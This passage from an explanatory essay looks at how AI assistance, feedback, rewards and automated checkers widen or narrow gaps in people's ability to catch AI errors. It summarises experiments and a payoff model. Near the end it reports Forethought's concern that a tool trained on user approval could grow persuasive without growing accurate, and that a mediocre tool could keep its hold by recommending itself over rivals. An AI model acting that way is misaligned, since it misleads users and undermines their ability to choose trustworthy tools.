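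After each practice problem, some participants received a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to notice next. Others earned points, which had no cash value, and earned more for requesting less help. A right answer earned ten points if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer.

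| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Right answers on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Among people who practised with AI, those who received feedback got about 66 per cent of the test right, compared with 60 per cent for those who did not. People who practised without AI scored about the same as the feedback group, so feedback seems to have prevented a loss rather than produced an extra gain. The evidence is borderline, because the effects on requests for answers and on test scores were statistically significant only because the researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for a change in the predicted direction. The points made people use the assistant less but did not detectably improve their scores.

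In this experiment, each extra point on the need for cognition scale was associated with about half the odds of asking for a full answer and almost twice the odds of solving a test problem. But Maier and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition, trust in AI or confidence changed how much feedback helped. The unequal benefit that Buçinca and colleagues reported did not appear here, perhaps because reading a short note takes little effort. The experiment could still have missed a modest difference.

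This kind of feedback may help people keep the skills they need for checking, but the experiment didn't test whether participants caught more AI errors. It also tested them straight after practice, so the benefit may not last.

### Paying for visible checking

An employer could pay workers to check the AI's output. In one version of their model, Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 points for each unit of effort a worker spends checking. More workers then find checking worthwhile, and fewer become less valuable to their employer because of AI. But the benefit depends heavily on ability.

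Leo and Hana, the weak and strong checkers from the earlier example, show why. Each unit of checking effort subtracts 1 point from a worker's payoff, and the reward reduces this to 0.8. Leo's first bit of checking would add only 0.595 points per unit of effort, so he still doesn't check, and his success rate stays at 65 per cent. Hana checks more, and her success rate rises from 80.5 to 81.6 per cent, so the gap between them grows by about 1 percentage point. The reward helps a worker with a reliability of 0.2 more, raising their success rate from 67.2 to 69.7 per cent.

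The reward can also lead people to use AI when they would do better without it, because only people who delegate can earn the reward. A worker with an efficiency of 0.73 and a reliability of 0.19 would normally work by hand and succeed 75 per cent of the time. With the reward, delegating and checking becomes slightly more attractive than working by hand, and the worker's success rate falls to about 70 per cent.

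In the model, the employer can see how much effort a worker puts into checking. A real employer sees only signs of that effort, such as ticked boxes, opened links and time spent on a page, and a worker can produce all of these without thinking about the answer.

Even people who check sincerely can earn a reward while catching few errors. At 10 cents for each answer checked, Priya, the accountant who rereads nearly everything, would earn $18 and catch about two of the 20 errors, while Daniel, who recalculates fewer answers, would earn $6 and catch about five.

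An employer could instead plant known errors in the AI's output and pay people for finding them. This would reward Daniel's method. Showing Priya the errors she missed might also help her improve, as pay and feedback together helped Shaw and Nave's participants. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or people would learn to find only the planted ones.

### Letting machines do the checking

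Software can make checking easier, or it can do the checking itself. Which of these it does greatly affects the gap between Leo and Hana. The table uses the same model and numbers as before. In the last row, a tool finds half of the AI's errors with no effort from the worker and no false alarms.

| Aid | Leo | Hana | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 80.5% | 15.5 |
| Reward for checking | 65.0% | 81.6% | 16.6 |
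| Checking takes half the effort | 67.2% | 82.5% | 15.3 |
| A tool finds half of the errors | 78.1% | 83.6% | 5.5 |

Easier checking helps Hana and Leo about equally, because Leo remains a poor checker. The tool that finds errors helps Leo far more, because it finds errors he can't. Hana keeps a small lead by looking for the errors the tool missed.

Real tools fall between the last two rows. Source tracing links a claim to the passage it came from. This mostly saves time, because the reader still has to judge the passage.

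A tool that checks claims can find errors by itself, but users still need skill to recognize its false alarms. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and the tool flags eight of the false ones and nine of the true ones. A reader who knows the subject can sort the 17 flagged claims fairly quickly, but one who doesn't must either research each of them or delete all 17 and lose nine true claims.

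A second AI model may also help the stronger user more. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 questions. Both are right on 70, only one is right on 20, and both make the same mistake on the other ten. Ben can't tell which model to believe when they disagree, so he guesses and gets ten of those 20 right. He scores 80, the same as with one model. Asha picks the right model three times out of four and scores 85. Ben still learns which 20 answers to check with someone who knows more.

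Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to removing the need for skill, because they work the same way for a beginner as for a professor. But a beginner may be less likely to notice when the proved statement is not the intended one. For example, someone who wants to prove that a program sorts lists alphabetically might prove only that its output is always in alphabetical order, which is also true of a program that always returns an empty list.

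### Choosing which checker to trust

When machines do the checking, people have to decide which machine to trust, and some will choose better than others. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues for building tools that help people find out what is true. It claims that current AI models are good enough for many useful tools, which mainly need investment in development. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power could build much stronger versions quickly.

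Forethought imagines software that shows where a claim came from, highlights persuasive but potentially misleading language, and attaches readers' corrections to anything online. It expects some people to adapt, such as politicians who switch to subtler language, but thinks the tools would still do more good than harm because a claim's origin is hard to fake. The argument is not backed by trials showing who would benefit.

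Forethought also worries that powerful tools could mislead people without anyone noticing. Developers can compare a forecast with what happens, but they have no similar test for whether an explanation of a difficult concept is right or merely satisfying. If they train a tool on what users find helpful, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. They could use another AI to judge the tool, but would then need to make sure the judge's errors didn't make matters worse.

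People could choose a forecasting tool by its record without understanding how it works, which would help those who are poor at judging individual forecasts. They would have much less evidence for choosing a tool that explains concepts or assesses moral arguments. Popularity could be a bad guide to either kind of tool. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

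A checking tool's early popularity could also be hard to reverse. Forethought describes how a mediocre tool might win people's trust before better ones exist, then keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Forethought's proposed safeguards include tools that outsiders can inspect and public evaluations by organisations with no commercial stake in the result. One skilled auditor could then protect many people who would never test a tool themselves, as long as they trusted the auditor.

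These safeguards would not ensure that everyone had equally good tools. Forethought warns that people with the best tools could use their better information to gain money or political influence, which would help them stay ahead. A careful person with a poor checker might then know less than a careless person with an excellent one. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on improving everyone's understanding or on improving that of the clearest thinkers. A free checker built into every web browser would mainly improve everyone's understanding, while an expensive one sold to investment firms could widen the gap even if it never made a mistake.
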